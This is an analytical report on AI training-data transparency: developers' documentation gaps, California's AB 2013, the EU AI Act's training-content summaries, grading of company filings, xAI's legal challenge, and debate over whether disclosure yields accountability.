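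Developers could discover some facts about a corpus but may not have looked for them, such as how many medical records or test questions it contains. OpenAI's own papers show that it has missed some of these. For GPT-3, it tried to remove text that overlapped with benchmarks, but a bug left some in, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* explains that retraining would have cost too much. This was interest on a debt in the software sense, because an early mistake had become too expensive to fix. While checking GPT-4, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally trained the model on parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, and left that benchmark out of its results. It was secretive about the rest of GPT-4's training data.

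Developers cited competition and safety as reasons for keeping details of their training data secret. Competition is a plausible reason to hide the exact mixture and filters, which take expensive experiments to get right, but a weaker reason to hide whether a corpus contains medical records. Safety could justify hiding methods that would help others build dangerous models, but a broad list of sources would help them little.

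Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, though the GPT-4 report doesn't list legal risk among its reasons for withholding details. Precel and colleagues recount that after Meta named Books3 as a source for LLaMA, a journalist identified more than 170,000 books in it and found that most were still under copyright. Authors have since sued Meta and other developers, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Meta disclosed much less about Llama 4's data than about the first LLaMA's, which fits Wan and colleagues' explanation but doesn't establish Meta's motive.

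Marone and Van Durme propose that companies use a compact record called a Bloom filter to reveal some of what is in their training data without publishing the text. A program cuts the corpus into consecutive 50-character pieces. For each piece, it switches on a few bits in a long row, at positions computed from the piece's text. To test a passage, the program computes the positions for every 50-character stretch and checks whether those bits are on. An exact copy of at least 99 characters must contain one whole piece, so the test will find it. About one stretch in a thousand matches by accident, but several matches spaced 50 characters apart are very unlikely to be chance.

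A filter built for the Pile takes up about 3% of the space of the dataset itself. If OpenAI released a similar filter, authors could check whether its corpus contained their books, which would address part of the complaint about secrecy. But the filter would not show that OpenAI knew what its corpus contained, because a program can build one without anyone examining the text.

Anyone testing what a developer knows about its training data has to ask for something that requires records. An auditor with access to the corpus could ask why each source was included and check that the answer was recorded before training. At most two of the 13 companies in the index had disclosed that a third party had direct access to their data. Deletion requests are another test, because a company must find a person's writing before it can remove it. Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta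 and xAI do not explain in their privacy policies whether or how such a request affects the training corpus.

A company gets credit on the index if it admits it lacks a piece of information and names the party that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy a training run used. The rule doesn't help when no one has the information. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, whose dates could show whether staff examined a source before training on it or only after someone complained.

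## Disclosure laws in California and the European Union, 2024 to 2026

The transparency index could grade only what companies chose to publish. Since August 2025, a European Union law and a California law have required some description of training data.

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the law covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022, and it also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's model. The summary must address twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces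 from a court order. They include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that other AI models generated.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including an open-source one, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content on an official form. The European Commission published the form on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

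The form requires more detail about some sources than others. A provider must name and link to every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind (text, images and so on). For pages it crawled itself, it must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. For licensed data, it need only tick "yes" and mark the kinds of content, because the European Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about their own deals. The form does not cover the proportions of the mixture, which the Commission treats as a trade secret.

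Datasheets, the 2018 forms for describing a dataset, covered most of the same ground in more depth:

| Datasheet question | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Why did someone create the dataset? | How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Only the purpose of the provider's crawlers |
| Who collected it, and from where? | Sources or owners | Large public datasets and top crawled domains, but no licensors |
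| When? | Collection period and date of first use | Latest collection date and crawling period |
| Is it a sample of a larger set? | Not listed | Only for large public datasets used in part |
| How did they clean it? | Whether they did, and why | Only measures on copyright opt-outs and illegal content |
| Did the people in it consent? | Only whether it has personal information | Only how the provider handles copyright opt-outs |
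| What should people use it for? | Not listed | Not listed |

A datasheet also describes a single dataset, whereas both laws let a company describe all the data it used in one document. Both set the deadline at the model's release, so a developer can comply by writing the description after training. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read the questions before collecting any data. The EU form leaves out most of the reasons for choosing a source or setting a filter, which are among the facts that nobody can recover later. Its section on filtering explicitly excludes choices made to improve the model's capability. California kept a question about purpose, but a developer can answer it in a sentence.

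### What OpenAI filed for GPT-5.2

OpenAI put GPT-5.2 on the European market on 11 December 2025, and the summary was due the same day. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began.

According to the disclosure, OpenAI trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, more than a million hours of audio, and between 10,000 and a million hours of video. It used Common Crawl and pages from its own crawler, GPTBot, gathered between about 2018 and August 2025. It also used data from people who use its products, including ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings. It generated synthetic data with GPT-5 and older models, and hired professionals to produce examples of office work.

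The size bands are too broad to convey much. The middle band for text runs from one billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range that would include both C4 and Dolma. The top band has no upper limit. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, compared the filings for eleven models and found SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, in the same text band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

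OpenAI did not give the dates of the Common Crawl snapshots it used, so nobody can look up which pages they contained. The form has only "yes" and "no" boxes for commercial licensing, but OpenAI added and ticked a third box, "Other", and wrote about "broad partnerships" without naming a partner. Where the form calls for domain names, OpenAI listed kinds of website, such as patent repositories, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals".

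OpenAI has some justification for omitting the domain list, since the Commission's notice describes the list as a summary in "narrative form". But the form's instructions call for names like "example.com" and suggest attaching a file. Ranking domains by amount of text is a simple count, and outsiders have done it for corpora they did not build. Unless OpenAI discarded the addresses of the pages it crawled, it could easily produce the list, so the omission looks like secrecy rather than documentation debt.

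The summary is much more detailed than OpenAI's 2023 description of GPT-4's data, which took up only part of a sentence. But it omits each source's share of the data, which the table for GPT-3 included. OpenAI's California filing is more general than the summary. According to Popular AI, it covers the company's systems together and sorts their data into a few groups, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data.

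### Grading the European summaries

Three researchers, two of them at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, designed a way to grade the European filings. Their paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), breaks the form into 242 checks, such as whether a provider gave its name and, separately, its contact details. An evaluator scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1, weighted by importance, and a second researcher verified the result. The researchers averaged the scores into two marks, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

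In January 2026 they searched first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. They found four summaries from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as a public summary:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
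| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft had answered a question about its use of public data by stating that it follows all laws on personal information.

These marks measure how well a developer completed the form, not how much the public learned. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little, so it could earn an A for usefulness without naming a supplier. The researchers also chose the weights and could not check a closed developer's answers against its data. Still, the gap between Apertus and Phi-4 is too wide for different weights to close.

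The large companies filed as enforcement approached. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), posted on 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab graded 38 of the 39 summaries it had found and judged that another 20 models should have had one. The typical grade was C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab reported that no provider listed the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl left out the version. Mistral did not name its crawler, and site owners need that name to block it. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention child sexual abuse material in the section on removing illegal content. OpenAI had filed for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

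A later, undated tally, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models without a summary. GPT-5.2's summary has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The best grades still go mostly to small or open developers, and the French company Pleias ranks highest. The models without a summary include four IBM Granite models, although IBM had a perfect score for data on the 2025 transparency index. Some of the 46 models may have summaries that the tally missed, because the EU keeps no register and companies post summaries wherever they like. Maynard had to extract SmolLM3's summary from the source code of a web app. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, also reports that the AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied.

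### xAI's challenge to the California law

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, and posted a brief disclosure the next day. xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues.

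The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified a secret. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the company wrote mostly about the industry in general and acknowledged that many developers use overlapping datasets. It never alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods unusual. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but a company has to describe the secret precisely enough for a court to distinguish it from common knowledge.

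The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. American courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a state compels speech, so the state must show a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it. Commercial speech gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial interest and a rule no broader than necessary. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they inform people choosing between products. Someone might want to know whether a developer had trained a model on medical data. He added that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning even under intermediate scrutiny, if evidence showed that high-level summaries do little for consumers. On xAI's claim that the word "dataset" was vague, he observed that the company had used it with ease throughout its complaint.

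xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, and the duty to publish remains in force. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, warn that a win for xAI on free speech would become a guide to attacking every state AI transparency law. They are lawyers who filed a brief on California's side, but the concern is reasonable, because the other laws also compel companies to describe their products.

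California argues both that the summaries are general enough to expose no secrets and that they are informative enough to help people compare systems. Filings as vague as OpenAI's support the first claim but weaken the second.

### Whether disclosure brings accountability

Bender and colleagues argued that without documentation, people harmed by a model have no recourse. The laws make it possible to ask how much recourse documentation gives them. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, are sceptical, and their argument starts from five levels of disclosure:

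| Level | What the developer provides | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the data | Learn whether it includes personal information |
| 1b | An account of how the developer got it | Compare collection and licensing practices |
| 2a | Yes-or-no answers about particular items | Check whether it includes their own book |
| 2b | A sample of the data | Judge whether it represents a population |
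| 2c | All of the data | Check any of the above directly |

One of the three gaps they identify, the specification gap, is between a law's purpose and what it makes companies disclose. The EU summary is meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights, but an author needs level 2a disclosure to do that, and neither law goes beyond level 1. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. The compact filters that Marone and Van Durme proposed would provide level 2a disclosure without publishing the text.

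There is a gap between requiring companies to disclose their training data and making sure they do so truthfully. Advocates often call data summaries "nutrition facts" for AI, so Shen and colleagues use food labels as a warning. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The government later gave up such checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A false data summary is harder to catch than a false vitamin count, because a model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it.

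AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Enforcement would probably come through California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. An honest disclosure, however, may help someone sue for copyright infringement. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors equals the maximum penalty for 600,000 violations, so a company with pirated books in its corpus has a strong financial reason to stay vague. The European fines are large enough to change that incentive if the AI Office imposes them, but the office will not check whether a provider used any particular work.

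The third gap, the impact gap, is between publishing information and changing what developers do or what the public understands. Shen and colleagues review earlier research on mandatory disclosure, which found that most people neither understand nor use what companies must tell them. This is less of a problem for data summaries than for food labels, because a journalist or regulator who reads a summary can act on behalf of many people who don't.

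Most of this is compatible with the 2021 argument, which held that documentation is necessary for accountability, not that it is enough. Shen and colleagues disagree with it more directly about bias. They point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model, since developers can give extra weight to under-represented groups during training. But developers must first know which groups are under-represented, so they need the kind of documentation Bender and colleagues wanted.

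Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that even a complete list of contents would not show why a developer included something, or how its crawler decided which pages to fetch first. Documentation written afterward also tends to turn improvised decisions into a tidy story, which hides where the developer could have chosen differently. The gaps that remained in the BookCorpus datasheet are consistent with this objection. The main weakness of the EU form is also that it leaves out most questions about reasons.

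But Orr goes too far in suggesting that disclosing a dataset's contents without the reasons for choosing them cannot produce meaningful accountability. Meta gave no detailed account of why it had chosen Books3 for LLaMA, but the dataset's name alone was enough for a journalist to identify many of the books, and authors later sued.

The better summaries let readers examine the training data themselves. Apertus scored 100% for its account of public datasets, and SmolLM3 scored 96% for transparency in the same section. The Commission defines a public dataset as one that anyone can download, so readers who have a name and a link can get the text and search it with tools that researchers have built since 2021, although they may still be unable to see what the developer filtered out. A level 1 disclosure can therefore provide much of level 2c, but not if it only says "Common Crawl" without a date.

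Some answers are useful even without access to the data. SpeakLeash reported that Bielik's training text includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland, which would help a local office in those regions decide whether the model suits its residents. Maynard found the question about user data more revealing than most. OpenAI and Meta answered yes, while the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 answered no, a difference customers can act on.

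The EU also has a rule for documentation debt. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to file summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. If a provider no longer has some of the information, or could retrieve it only at disproportionate cost, it may leave a gap, but it must publicly state and justify the gap. A company could use this exception to hide information it does have, and the AI Office would need to see internal records to detect this.
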